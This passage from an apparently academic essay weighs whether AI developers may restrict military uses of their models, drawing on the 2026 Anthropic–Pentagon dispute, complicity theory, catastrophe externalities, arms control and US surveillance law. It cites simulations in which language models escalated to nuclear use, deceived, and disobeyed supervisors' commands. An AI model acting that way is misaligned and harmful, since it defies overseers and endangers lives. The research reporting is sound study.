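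His argument applies better to the contract terms than to the model. By the end of February 2026, anyone who followed the news knew that Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans. If a company then publicly accepted an "any lawful use" term with no effective safeguard, Americans who feared surveillance could reasonably conclude that it ranked the contract above their fear. The company might have avoided that impression by publishing a binding limit of its own. The argument also fits Anthropic's first exception better than its second, because Americans worried about surveillance are better placed to experience the slight than the targets of a secret strike abroad.

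Even so, an insult is much less serious than a death. If a careful developer could prevent some deaths by staying in the contract, expressed harm would hardly justify leaving. The appeal to expressed harm is a good reply to the claim that the sale makes no difference to victims, but a weak one to a developer who claims that the sale makes things better.

Christensen sketches another reply that does not depend on what victims perceive. A seller who reasons "they will suffer anyway, so we may as well be paid" treats other people's vulnerability as a business opportunity. An undertaker also earns money from death, but does so by easing grief, whereas the arms seller profits by contributing to the harm. Christensen doesn't develop the idea, but it fits AI developers fairly well. It applies to both secret contracts and general models if the company knows of the wrongful use and sells for the money.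 It does not apply to a company that takes part to make the system less dangerous, since that company is closer to the undertaker.

Two features of the AI market also weaken the objection. Christensen assumes that one sale of weapons replaces another, but in 2025 the Pentagon gave contracts to four AI developers, none of which replaced another. A second or third model can add capacity, provide a backup if the first fails, and lower the price, so one company's supply may increase the harm even though others supply too. Whether a company is replaceable also depends partly on what its rivals expect. "We Will Not Be Divided" says that the government was trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in" (quoted in Reece 2026). If Google and OpenAI would each sell only because it expected the other to, neither could rely on the objection once both were willing to refuse together.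 This reply requires every capable supplier to join, however, because a single willing one would restore the objection.

### Refusing, controlling and leaving people undefended

Complicity concerns a developer's own contribution. A developer that withholds its model from a use has met its obligation under this argument, even if the army uses another company's model instead. The argument does not justify stopping the army, pressuring other suppliers or sabotaging the system from within. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia go further and suggest that researchers who cannot avoid military funding look for ways to sabotage the military agenda behind it through collective direct action. That needs a different defence, since a person who secretly spoils work they have agreed to do deceives the customer and may endanger people who rely on the result.

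A developer that approves military strikes case by case helps to plan them. Under Lepora and Goodin's framework, its knowledge of the details, its closeness to the act and its consent all increase its blame if a strike turns out to be wrong. Case-by-case approval could let a company permit just strikes and refuse unjust ones, but a company that wants to avoid complicity in wrongful killing has good reason to stay out of individual operations and decide in advance which categories of use it will not supply.

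Refusal can also wrong people. In an earlier paper, *Weapons, Security, & Oppression*, Christensen argues that everyone has a right to physical safety, that states have a duty to protect it, and that they cannot do so without weapons. Someone must therefore be permitted to sell them weapons. If an AI model could stop missiles or detect an attack on a power grid, a developer that withheld it might leave people exposed to harm they had a right to be protected from.

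Christensen's argument supports the conclusion that somebody may sell, but not that any one company must. Where several suppliers can provide the defensive tool, one company's refusal leaves nobody undefended. If other companies can easily replace the developer, its refusal does not weaken the country's defence. If they can't, the refusal may weaken it, but then the developer's supply makes a real difference and the charge of complicity applies in full. A critic of developer restrictions therefore cannot claim, about the same use of the same model, both that refusal weakens defence and that the developer's supply makes no difference. Both claims can be true of different uses, though. A company that refuses all military work may leave a gap in missile defence that nobody else can fill, while a rival readily provides the surveillance tools that the company objected to. A narrow restriction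 is much less likely to have this result.

One difficulty remains, because Amodei accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence. An attack by thousands of drones, for example, might come too fast for human operators to approve each shot. Christensen's paper is about states that arm oppressive allies in the name of security, but it suggests three tests a government would have to meet before it could say that a developer's refusal wrongs its citizens. The weapon must really make people safer. It must be needed for adequate protection, because nobody has a right to the greatest protection possible, just as a mother in a safe neighbourhood with locks and an alarm does not owe her child a private guard. And there must be no acceptable alternative. An autonomous weapon that often shoots at the wrong target would probably fail the first test. But a reliable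 one might pass all three, and a developer that still refused to supply it would need a reason other than unreliability.

Supplying a model may be right overall even when it contributes to a wrong. Lepora and Goodin hold that complicity remains wrong in itself but can be justified when it is the only way to achieve a greater good, as when a doctor treats a prisoner whom others are torturing. A developer could reason the same way about a contract that will protect many people but probably lead to some abuse. The complicity argument therefore supports a permission to refuse more securely than a duty to refuse, because the duty depends on whether the good outweighs the wrong.

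How a company leaves also matters. A developer that has never sold to the military has no military users who depend on it, but by February 2026 the government had been using Claude for well over a year, and soldiers and analysts who relied on it could have come to harm if it had vanished overnight. Amodei's offer to help the Pentagon move to another supplier partly met Anthropic's responsibility to these users, although helping to install a less restricted model would have made Anthropic a small contributor to whatever the Pentagon did with it.

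## The argument that states watch adversaries and neglect global catastrophe

The argument about catastrophe, unlike the one about a developer's complicity in a wrong, applies even where nobody intends harm. Governments judge a military AI system mainly by the advantage it gives them over their rivals, but part of the danger falls on everyone. A system that misreads a crisis could help start a nuclear war, a malfunction could look like an attack, and operators could lose control of software that acts by itself. These are global catastrophic risks, meaning they threaten severe damage to humanity worldwide. Since most of the victims would live in other countries, a government has too little reason to avoid such events and will accept too much risk. Somebody else must therefore limit the risk, and a developer can do so through the terms on which it supplies its model.

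The usual reason for regulating polluters is that they harm outsiders, which economists call an externality. Nobody can regulate a powerful government in the same way, so the argument relies on companies to set limits. Even if states are failing, the argument holds only if the developer is more careful than the state it supplies and its limits reduce the danger to the world.

### A deployment that pays for one state

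Suppose a state can use an AI system to speed up its military decisions in a crisis, and values the resulting advantage at $20 billion. The system also brings a 0.1 per cent chance of setting off a war that would do $50 trillion of damage worldwide, so the expected cost is 0.1 per cent of $50 trillion, or $50 billion. If a quarter of the damage would fall on the state itself, its own expected cost is only $12.5 billion. The state therefore has an incentive to use the system, even though the expected cost to the world is greater than the state's gain. The figures are invented to illustrate this incentive, and money is a poor measure of deaths.

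| Who decides | Gain | Share of the damage | Expected loss | Result | Highest risk worth taking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The world as a whole | $20 billion | 100% | $50 billion | −$30 billion | 0.04% |
| The state | $20 billion | 25% | $12.5 billion | +$7.5 billion | 0.16% |
| A developer worth $50 billion | $0.1 billion | 0.1% | $0.05 billion | +$0.05 billion | 0.2% |

The state gains from deploying whenever its benefit, *B*, is greater than *s* × *p* × *C*, where *p* is the probability of the catastrophe, *C* is the worldwide damage and *s* is the state's share of that damage. The world gains only if *B* is greater than *p* × *C*. In the example, deploying any system worth between $12.5 billion and $50 billion to the state benefits the state but leaves the world worse off. A state that bears a quarter of the damage will tolerate four times as much risk as it should, and one that bears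 a hundredth will tolerate a hundred times as much.

If anything, the table's result for the world is too favourable, because it counts the state's whole advantage as a gain even though a military advantage is largely a loss for others.

The example covers only dangers that cross borders. If an autonomous weapon fires on its own side, the state suffers the harm and has a strong reason to fix the weapon. The example therefore does not apply to Amodei's worry that unreliable weapons would endanger American troops, though it may apply to his worry about civilians when they are foreign.

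### When a company would be more careful

The developer in the last row makes a profit of $100 million on the contract. A war would wipe out its entire value of $50 billion, a thousandth of the total damage. Its expected loss is $50 million, so it also gains from the deployment, and it would accept a slightly higher risk of war than the state would. If a state is untrustworthy because it bears only a quarter of the damage, a company that bears a thousandth seems a poor choice to guard against that risk.

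However, the company also receives a tiny share of the benefit. A party's caution depends on how much it could gain compared with how much it could lose. A developer worth $200 billion, with the same contract, would have an expected loss of $200 million against a profit of $100 million. It would refuse the contract out of self-interest, at a level of risk that the state would accept. A large company with a small military business can thus be more cautious than its government, while a start-up that depends on defence contracts is likely to be less cautious.

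This assumes that executives take a one-in-a-thousand chance seriously, which companies often fail to do. Other pressures might help. A developer that endangers its customers and staff in other countries can lose them, whereas foreigners have no vote in the state that deploys the system. Legal liability could make the company pay for more of the damage, though never more than it owns. Its owners may also care about harm to strangers for moral reasons. But competition pushes the other way, because a developer afraid of falling behind its competitors is in much the same position as a state afraid of falling behind its adversaries.

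### The Pentagon's strategy of January 2026

The Department of War's (2026) AI strategy is good evidence that at least one government thinks mainly about its rivals. In the strategy, a memorandum sent to the Pentagon's senior leaders on 9 January, Hegseth described military AI as a race for the foreseeable future and concluded that "speed wins". He wanted the newest models in service within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying them. One of his seven priority projects was to develop AI agents for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", the kill chain being the steps from finding a target to attacking it.

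He was also open about the price. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the degree to which a model does what people intend it to do, so he was accepting some misbehaviour in exchange for speed. He told officials to treat trade-offs between risks "as if we were at war" and to clear away "blockers" in areas that included testing and certification. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" would have the power to waive any requirement that did not come from a statute. The measures of progress he asked for included the speed of deployment, the length of operational cycles, how much staff used the systems and what effect this had on missions. None of these would register a near miss with another country's forces. (The strategy has classified annexes, which may contain more.)

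All this supports the premise that states judge military AI by advantage, but it doesn't prove that Hegseth ignored harm to foreigners. He was weighing one danger against another, and falling behind could endanger the world if the rival who gets ahead is more reckless. He was also trying to hurry a large bureaucracy, so his memorandum would naturally dwell on the risks of delay. It is also only one document from one administration, which makes it weak evidence of how states in general behave.

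### Language models in simulated crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, studied how language models behave in a military crisis by having GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash act as the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. The models played 21 games with 329 turns in all. In each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. The possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that model was told this was an accident.

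In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind intended for the battlefield. Claude used them in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. The models reached all-out nuclear war three times, always in games with a deadline. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action and an accident escalated it to all-out war. Eight of the available actions were concessions, and no model chose any of them. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear threats and strikes.

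GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons in simulated crises without a deadline, but it used them in every one that had a deadline. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) concludes that a single scenario may not be enough to evaluate a model. An army that tested a model only without a deadline could badly misjudge how it would act under time pressure.

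The games' design probably encouraged aggression. In some scenarios, a model was told that its opportunity might not come again, and the models competed for territory. Each pair of models met only six times, and there were no human players for comparison. Payne also points out that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions.

A much larger experiment found far less use of nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight American and Chinese models, including GPT-5.2, on 151 scenarios about nuclear policy. The researchers varied the wording and the country that the model was advising, and asked every version five times, which produced 380,560 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, a model could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. Every model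 recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers, and nuclear threats in between 8 and 22 per cent, depending on the model.

These rates are not directly comparable with Payne's, because a game contains many decisions and is counted if even one of them is a nuclear strike. But the contrast suggests that a model that is cautious when asked an isolated question may become less cautious in a long contest with an opponent.

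The answers were also unstable. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. On 24 per cent of the escalation prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers when they advised North Korea and in 10 per cent when they advised the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in strategy, as Jensen and colleagues note. Such differences cannot explain why identical runs disagreed, and an official who asked only once would not see the disagreement.

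Older models had shown similar tendencies. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment where five models played eight nations through a 14-day crisis. All of them escalated at first, and none de-escalated over the course of a simulation. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reports that Xu and colleagues tested 12 models in 2025 and found that some disobeyed their supervisor's commands and launched nuclear strikes, and that models that reasoned more were no safer.

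The experiments are evidence of how dangerous the technology is, not of whether governments neglect the danger. They would matter most if an army gave a model the final decision. Jensen and colleagues report that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have promised in some form to keep humans in control of the use of nuclear weapons. But a model can influence the decision by shaping the assessments and options that reach the people who make it. Fujimoto and Benz note that the Pentagon's plan to link its command systems, in which AI is supposed to process incoming information, includes nuclear command, control and communications.

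Fujimoto and Benz give the example of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer whose computer reported five incoming American missiles in September 1983. Procedure required him to notify his superiors of an attack, but he distrusted the system and told them it was a false alarm. The satellites turned out to have mistaken sunlight on clouds for missiles. An officer in Petrov's position today would be less likely to catch such an error if an AI system had already turned the raw signals into a confident summary.

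### When states have limited shared dangers

The history of arms control is the best evidence against the premise that states neglect global catastrophe. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences, banned a whole class of missiles and cut their long-range nuclear forces. Each gave up weapons that might have given it an advantage and accepted intrusive checks. Fujimoto and Benz describe two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, that looked the same from outside, although a treaty banned only the SS-20. Experts built a detector that could tell them apart by the neutrons from their warheads.

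The example above can explain why states sometimes do this. Suppose two states can each deploy the system, and an advantage for one is an equal loss for the other. Each would bear a quarter of the damage from a catastrophe. If both deploy, their advantages cancel out and the world runs the risk twice. The table shows the expected result for one state.

| | Rival holds back | Rival deploys |
|---|---|---|
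| State holds back | 0 | −$32.5 billion |
| State deploys | +$7.5 billion | −$25 billion |

Whatever its rival does, each state is better off deploying, so both deploy and each expects to lose $25 billion. An agreement to hold back would save both that loss, even if neither cared about the rest of the world. But it works only if each can check that the other is complying, since a state that cheats gains $7.5 billion and the state it cheats loses $32.5 billion.

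The history of arms control fits this argument fairly well. Nuclear treaties came about between two powers that could count each other's missiles and would both have been destroyed in a nuclear war. The Biological Weapons Convention bans equally frightening weapons, but decades of negotiation have not given it a formal verification system. Fujimoto and Benz attribute this to the number of governments and private companies involved, the global spread of research skills, and the peaceful uses of most of the research. The nuclear record is also weaker now, because New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026.

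States do limit shared dangers when their rivals accept the same limit and each side can verify it, so the claim that they neglect global catastrophe is too strong. Limits on military AI, like those on biological weapons, are harder to verify than limits on missiles. Software is easy to copy and hide, civilian and military versions may be almost identical, and an inspector cannot tell from a satellite photograph whether a person or a program chose a target.

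### What Washington and Beijing agreed in autumn 2026

The United States and China have nevertheless begun to address the dangers they share. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). They also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs, but analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating. The incident channel addresses one of the shared dangers directly, because a government whose system has malfunctioned could use it to explain that it isn't attacking.

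The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that both sides accept that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". He said that competition between the two countries would not affect this. In the same interview he argued that American companies needed to keep their technological lead, as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. (Governments also decided in Geneva that month to start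 drafting rules on autonomous weapons.)

If the agreement holds, it is a counterexample to the premise, because both governments would be giving up a possible advantage to reduce a common danger. But Udinmwen (2026) pointed out a week later, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that neither government had explained how it would work. Bessent's wording is also narrow, because a general who orders an invasion is a human involved in launching a major operation, even if thousands of drones then pick their own targets. Anthropic's ban on fully autonomous weapons covers those drones, so it goes well beyond what the presidents are said to have agreed.

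### Developers by the same standard

A developer that claims to protect the world from a shared danger ought to have a policy on that danger. Such a policy would naturally appear in its frontier safety framework, the document in which a company describes how it will manage catastrophic risks from its most advanced models. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 of these frameworks against 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent.

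The frameworks tend to focus on dangers listed in advance, such as cyberattacks and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. These are mostly things terrorists or criminals might do with a model. The lists leave out an ordinary army using a model to choose targets or advise on a crisis, which could also lead to catastrophe. Most of the companies scored close to zero on finding risks that nobody had listed beforehand, so they are unlikely to discover this omission by following their own procedures. Their plans for preventing loss of control, which is as much a military danger as a civilian one, mainly described research still to be done.

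Stelling and colleagues also found that several companies measure their models' risk relative to competitors, which could let standards slip across the whole industry. This is close to the reasoning in Hegseth's memorandum, with other companies in place of China.

These scores cover only written commitments, and a company may do better or worse in practice. Developers also set military limits in separate usage policies, but these normally list forbidden uses without estimating how likely each one is to cause a disaster. That makes it hard to tell whether the company has considered the danger to the world.

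Others besides companies make the same omission. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by Chinese and foreign companies and researchers, calls military applications an important part of AI safety but excludes them from its scope. It assesses how ready 24 countries are to govern advanced AI in civilian life.

Anthropic's conduct in the dispute only partly supports the idea that developers take a wider view than states. In his statement of 26 February, Amodei presented military AI as a way for democracies to defend themselves and defeat their autocratic adversaries, which is also how the Pentagon sees it. His surveillance ban protected only Americans. That limit may be justified, since a government that watches its own citizens can use what it learns to stay in power. But a company that weighed harm to everyone equally would at least have had to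 explain the limit.

The ban on fully autonomous weapons fits the argument better, because a weapon that acts alone could start a fight that nobody ordered. But Amodei's reasons for it had little to do with escalation between states. Limits based on the argument about global catastrophe would apply first to the systems whose mistakes could cause the most widespread harm. They might rule out using a model to assess nuclear warnings, to retaliate automatically, or to act against another nuclear power faster than officials can check its work. Limiting a model that sorts drone footage in a small war would matter much less, though that use might be objectionable on other grounds.

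### AI researchers as arms controllers

Fujimoto and Benz, who work at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, agree with much of this account of the problem but propose a different solution. They argue that arms control has reduced catastrophic risks before, but that its practitioners are not ready for AI because they have no agreed definitions of the dangerous capabilities and no way to verify that a model will not make a catastrophic decision. They say only AI researchers can supply these, so researchers should take a leading role in arms control.

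They propose work on verification, on how adversaries can cooperate, and on how to notice when humans are gradually losing control of military systems. Verification might include monitoring how much computing power armies use for AI, on the untested hypothesis that computing power is a better indicator of danger in military systems than in others. They also suggest that each country might do best to insist that its *adversaries* keep humans in charge. Enemy officers may be hostile, but an autonomous system could also be indifferent to human life. This plausibly explains why Washington and Beijing could agree on the principle in Shenzhen while agreeing on little else.

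The proposal makes developers less important than the original argument does. If the problem is that states cannot verify each other's promises, a developer can help most by providing a method of verification, which a ban in its own contracts does not do. The proposal also does not give companies any right to decide. Fujimoto and Benz cite a warning by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison that private companies developing AI may undervalue national interests.

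But a treaty may take many years, and Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for one. They recommend caution in the meantime. A developer could reasonably treat its own restriction as a temporary precaution, to be replaced if governments agree on something better. Fujimoto and Benz go too far, however, when they argue that no arms control agreement could realistically be enforced if armies used today's models. They cite simulations in which models deceived and disobeyed. An agreement to keep models out of certain decisions altogether would still depend on governments being honest, but not on the models being so.

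### Whether restraint helps less careful rivals

Many people who accept that military AI is dangerous still oppose restrictions by American companies. They argue that Chinese or Russian developers will not restrict themselves, so American restraint will only give an advantage to governments that care less about safety. Hegseth's claim that delay is riskier than imperfect alignment depends on a similar argument. Critics of arms control also argue that limiting weapons can make war more likely by upsetting a balance of power that had kept both sides cautious.

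In the two-state example, the objection is correct about the national interest. If the rival is going to deploy anyway, a state that holds back expects to lose $32.5 billion, compared with $25 billion if it deploys too. So if a company's refusal stopped its country from deploying because no other domestic supplier filled the gap, that country's expected loss would rise by $7.5 billion.

For the world, the result is the opposite, because one state's gain cancels the other's loss and only the danger of catastrophe is left. The expected damage is $100 billion with two deployments and $50 billion with one, so restraint by one state halves the danger even if the other never reciprocates. The exception is when being ahead makes the rival more dangerous. If the rival's chance of causing a catastrophe rose from 0.1 per cent to more than 0.2 per cent, the world would have been safer with both states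 deploying. Nobody can measure such probabilities, but the objection holds only if being ahead more than doubles the rival's risk. If the rival is careless but would behave the same either way, a second deployment only increases the danger to the world.

The example leaves out the possibility that the rival wins and uses its power badly. Someone who thinks a Chinese victory would be a catastrophe in its own right should count that against restraint, and it could easily outweigh the other factors. Amodei evidently shares some of this concern, since he wants democracies to have powerful military AI.

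Payne's games offer some evidence for both sides. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 signalled restraint and acted on it. Its opponents learned that they could safely escalate, and it lost all four of those games against other models. But when it played against itself in a dispute over an alliance, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. Two copies of Claude were using nuclear weapons by the fourth turn. Restraint failed against an aggressive opponent and worked when it was mutual, as we would expect from the example. However, a handful of games between language models is weak evidence about real governments. A move in a crisis also differs from a decision about what to buy, because an army that declines one unreliable system can still threaten to use its other weapons.

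How much a restriction helps a rival depends on what it covers. A ban on the mass surveillance of Americans gives China's armed forces next to nothing, so the arms-race objection hardly applies to Anthropic's first exception. The second exception, for fully autonomous weapons, could put the United States at some disadvantage if those weapons worked well. If Amodei was right in February 2026 that the models were too unreliable for them, the Pentagon was giving up a weapon that would often have failed, and a rival that rushed to build one would have gained little. But once such weapons are reliable enough to win battles, a developer can justify still refusing to supply them only if a rival has accepted the same limit or if there is convincing reason to think that the danger to the world outweighs the disadvantage to its own country.

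## The argument from slow law

Even a government that took every danger seriously would need time to write rules for a new technology. Regulatory lag is the time between a technology creating a problem and the law dealing with it. According to the argument from slow law, a developer may set its own limits during that time. The claim is modest because the developer would follow the law once legislators passed one.

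David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained in 1980 why it is so hard for law to keep up with technology. Early on, nobody can foresee what harm a technology will do, or know which rules to write. By the time the harm is obvious, people have built their work around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. This problem is called the Collingridge dilemma. For instance, when an army first adopts a language model, no one knows which uses will go wrong, but five years later its analysts may be unable to work without it.

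The argument has four premises:

1. The law does not yet address the use.
2. Serious harm may come before it does.
3. The developer can act sooner than the legislature.
4. A private limit is better than none in the meantime.

The third premise is the easiest to accept, since a company can change its usage policy in a day. It can drop a limit just as quickly, as Google did when it withdrew its pledge on weapons. The dilemma supports the second premise and gives a reason to act early, while few people depend on the use. But developers face it too, since they also have to guess at harms that haven't happened yet. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to reverse, and a contract term is easier to reverse than a statute.

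The first premise is the most doubtful. "Not yet" implies that legislators would have dealt with the use if they had got round to it, but they may have considered it and left it alone.

### Buying what would otherwise need a warrant

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches and often requires the government to get a warrant first. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* explains how agencies avoid the warrant requirement by buying data. In 2018 the Supreme Court held in *Carpenter v. United States* that the government needs a warrant to make a phone company hand over seven days of a customer's location records. In June 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*, the Court extended that reasoning to much shorter periods, because even one trip can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally. Agencies hold that the warrant requirement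 covers only records they force a company to disclose. If a phone app gathers the same locations and a data broker sells them, an agency can buy them without asking a judge.

The Pentagon admits it buys such data but has not revealed how much. Press reports suggest the amounts are large. Special Operations Command reportedly bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. Several branches of the military have reportedly paid for a database of internet traffic that grows by over 100 billion records a day and in some cases includes people's browsing history.

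None of this depends on language models. Intelligence agencies already had software, such as Palantir's Gotham, that combined purchased records into an account of someone's routines and contacts. Amodei argued that powerful AI can assemble "scattered, individually innocuous data" into a picture of anyone's life, automatically and for huge numbers of people. According to Just Security, older tools mostly matched records that shared an identifier, such as a phone number, and analysts first had to sort the information into categories. A language model can also read unsorted posts and transcripts, recognise an anonymous author from the style and substance of the writing, and infer political views that the author never stated. An analyst could ask it who in a dataset is likely to join a protest.

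*All Lawful Use*, published anonymously on Astral Codex Ten, points out that cost used to limit this kind of surveillance. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose an analyst needs an hour to read one month of one person's records. Doing this for a million people would take 500 analysts a full year and cost perhaps $50 million. If a model can do it for ten cents a person, the bill is $100,000. The law on buying data is the same in both cases, but watching everyone is practical only in the second.

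The number of mistakes would also grow. If 100 of the million people were dangerous, and the model found all of them but wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the rest, it would produce about 10,000 false alarms. Roughly 99 of every 100 people flagged would be innocent, and some could end up on a watchlist that is nearly impossible to challenge.

Anthropic had some reason to think the Pentagon wanted this kind of analysis. Yank-Jacobs (2026) cites a report in The Atlantic that the department wanted to use Claude on data that could include Americans' movements, credit card transactions and search queries. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had "no interest in using AI to conduct mass surveillance of Americans", which he called illegal, according to Newswav's *One of the lawmakers in illegal orders video introduces bill*. The two accounts are compatible because the Pentagon does not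 count purchases of commercial data as mass domestic surveillance. Curtis Langlotz, a professor of radiology and medicine, says in *Who Decides How America Uses AI in War?* (Langlotz, Zegart and colleagues, 2026) that the public probably understands "mass surveillance" much more broadly than federal regulators do. He also asks whether rules from a time when human analysts could sift only a tiny fraction of the available intelligence should still apply when AI can do the work of thousands of analysts.

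### Late or divided?

Amodei wrote that such surveillance is legal "only because the law has not yet caught up" with AI. But Congress has known for years that agencies buy data and has tried several times to stop them.

In 2023 the House of Representatives amended the annual defence bill to close the gap, without opposition, according to the Congressional Hispanic Caucus' *Letter urging Fourth Amendment protections in FISA reauthorization*. Congressional leaders stripped a similar ban from a 2024 defence bill. A senior Republican aide complained that this left "a giant loophole in our country's privacy laws", according to Reader Supported News' *US Lawmakers Move to Kill the FBI's Warrantless Wiretap Access*. Also in 2024, a bipartisan majority of the House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, but the Senate did not take it up. The bill would have stopped federal agencies, including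 the Pentagon, from buying certain sensitive data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. Demand Progress' *Broad coalition opposes FISA reauth until AI data broker loophole is closed* (2026) notes that senators voted on the same reform as an amendment to a surveillance law, but Congress did not enact it.

Reformers tried again in 2026, when Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act was due to expire. Section 702 lets intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without a warrant, and the agencies also collect many Americans' messages in the process. Buying data is a separate power, but the government badly wanted the renewal, so reformers had a good opportunity to demand a ban on purchases in return. The Government Surveillance Reform Act, led by Senator Ron Wyden, includes the ban that the House passed in 2024.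 POGO's *FISA Reform Needs to Happen Now* describes a second bipartisan bill, the SAFE Act, which also deals with data brokers.

Congress passed neither of these bills and didn't renew Section 702. On 29 April the House voted 235 to 191 for a renewal that critics quoted by Common Dreams said contained no meaningful reform. The Senate declined to take it up, and the two chambers agreed on a short extension instead, The Washington Times (2026) reported. On 5 June seven Republican senators joined the Democrats to block a longer renewal, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026). The House failed to pass another short extension on 11 June, and Section 702 lapsed the next day.

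The collection went on regardless. Sledge (2026) explains in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that a court had approved it in March for a year, so agencies may continue until 17 March 2027. In November the heads of the intelligence agencies and the Attorney General asked Congress to restore the law. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that on 18 November it was still undecided whether the annual defence bill would include the restoration. Privacy advocates would rather wait for the new Congress, because they expect its Democratic majorities to be more open to reform.

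Rules on the purchases are missing mostly because members of Congress disagreed about them. Only one chamber voted to restrict the practice, and leaders removed a ban from a must-pass bill. Amodei mentioned "bipartisan opposition in Congress" to the purchases, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that the law was merely late.

The government has also withdrawn some rules on its own use of AI. In 2024 President Biden issued a memorandum and framework on AI in national security, which Just Security considers an important step despite the discretion they left to agencies. President Trump rescinded both on 5 June 2026. The White House's replacement, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), forbids "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities", but like an "any lawful use" term, it bans only what is already illegal.

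Amodei's case is stronger on the analysis of the records than on their purchase, because Congress had debated whether agencies may buy them but had hardly considered what a language model could do with them. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, told Pentagon nominees in early 2026 that there was "really no law" on military AI and that Congress was to blame.

### What the Pentagon's directive requires

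The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" and rigorous testing of hardware and software, including trials under realistic conditions. With some exceptions, senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, as DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reported.

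If the Pentagon applied its testing rules strictly, a weapon that ran on an unreliable model would fail them and Anthropic's ban would be unnecessary. But the directive is a weak safeguard because it doesn't define "appropriate", which the government has called a flexible term that can mean different things for different weapons. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues that the definitions need updating because people cannot agree on what an autonomous weapon is.

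The directive is also a policy and not a statute, so the Pentagon can change it or set it aside, and Hegseth's "Barrier Removal Board" could probably waive it. A developer that accepts an "any lawful use" term therefore risks agreeing to rules that its customer can rewrite. OpenAI officials said that their contract meant the law in force when the parties signed it, but *All Lawful Use* calls this reading highly unusual, and a national security lawyer consulted for the paper agreed.

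Trump's memorandum of 5 June ordered a new version of the directive within 90 days, followed by annual reviews. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that a rapid rewrite could endanger American troops and allies. He was especially worried about shorter testing and less room for commanders to use their own judgement. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline of 3 September. Meanwhile, it has been moving ahead with the weapons. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that an internal memo set deadlines for a new command devoted to autonomous warfare, two months after Hegseth had proposed it.

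### Thirteen years in Geneva

International law has moved even more slowly. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for 13 years, under a UN convention on conventional weapons whose members decide by consensus. On 21 November 2026 they agreed to start drafting rules. The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) that experts have two years to produce a text and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules.

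The talks avoided the first half of the Collingridge dilemma, because diplomats foresaw the danger when few such weapons existed and the technology was still easy to change. They then disagreed for so long that armies had time to start building the weapons. This supports the premise that harm may come before law. But the delay came largely from governments that understood the proposals and did not want to be bound by them, so a developer cannot claim to be only doing early what all these governments would eventually do.

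### A test for telling lag from permission

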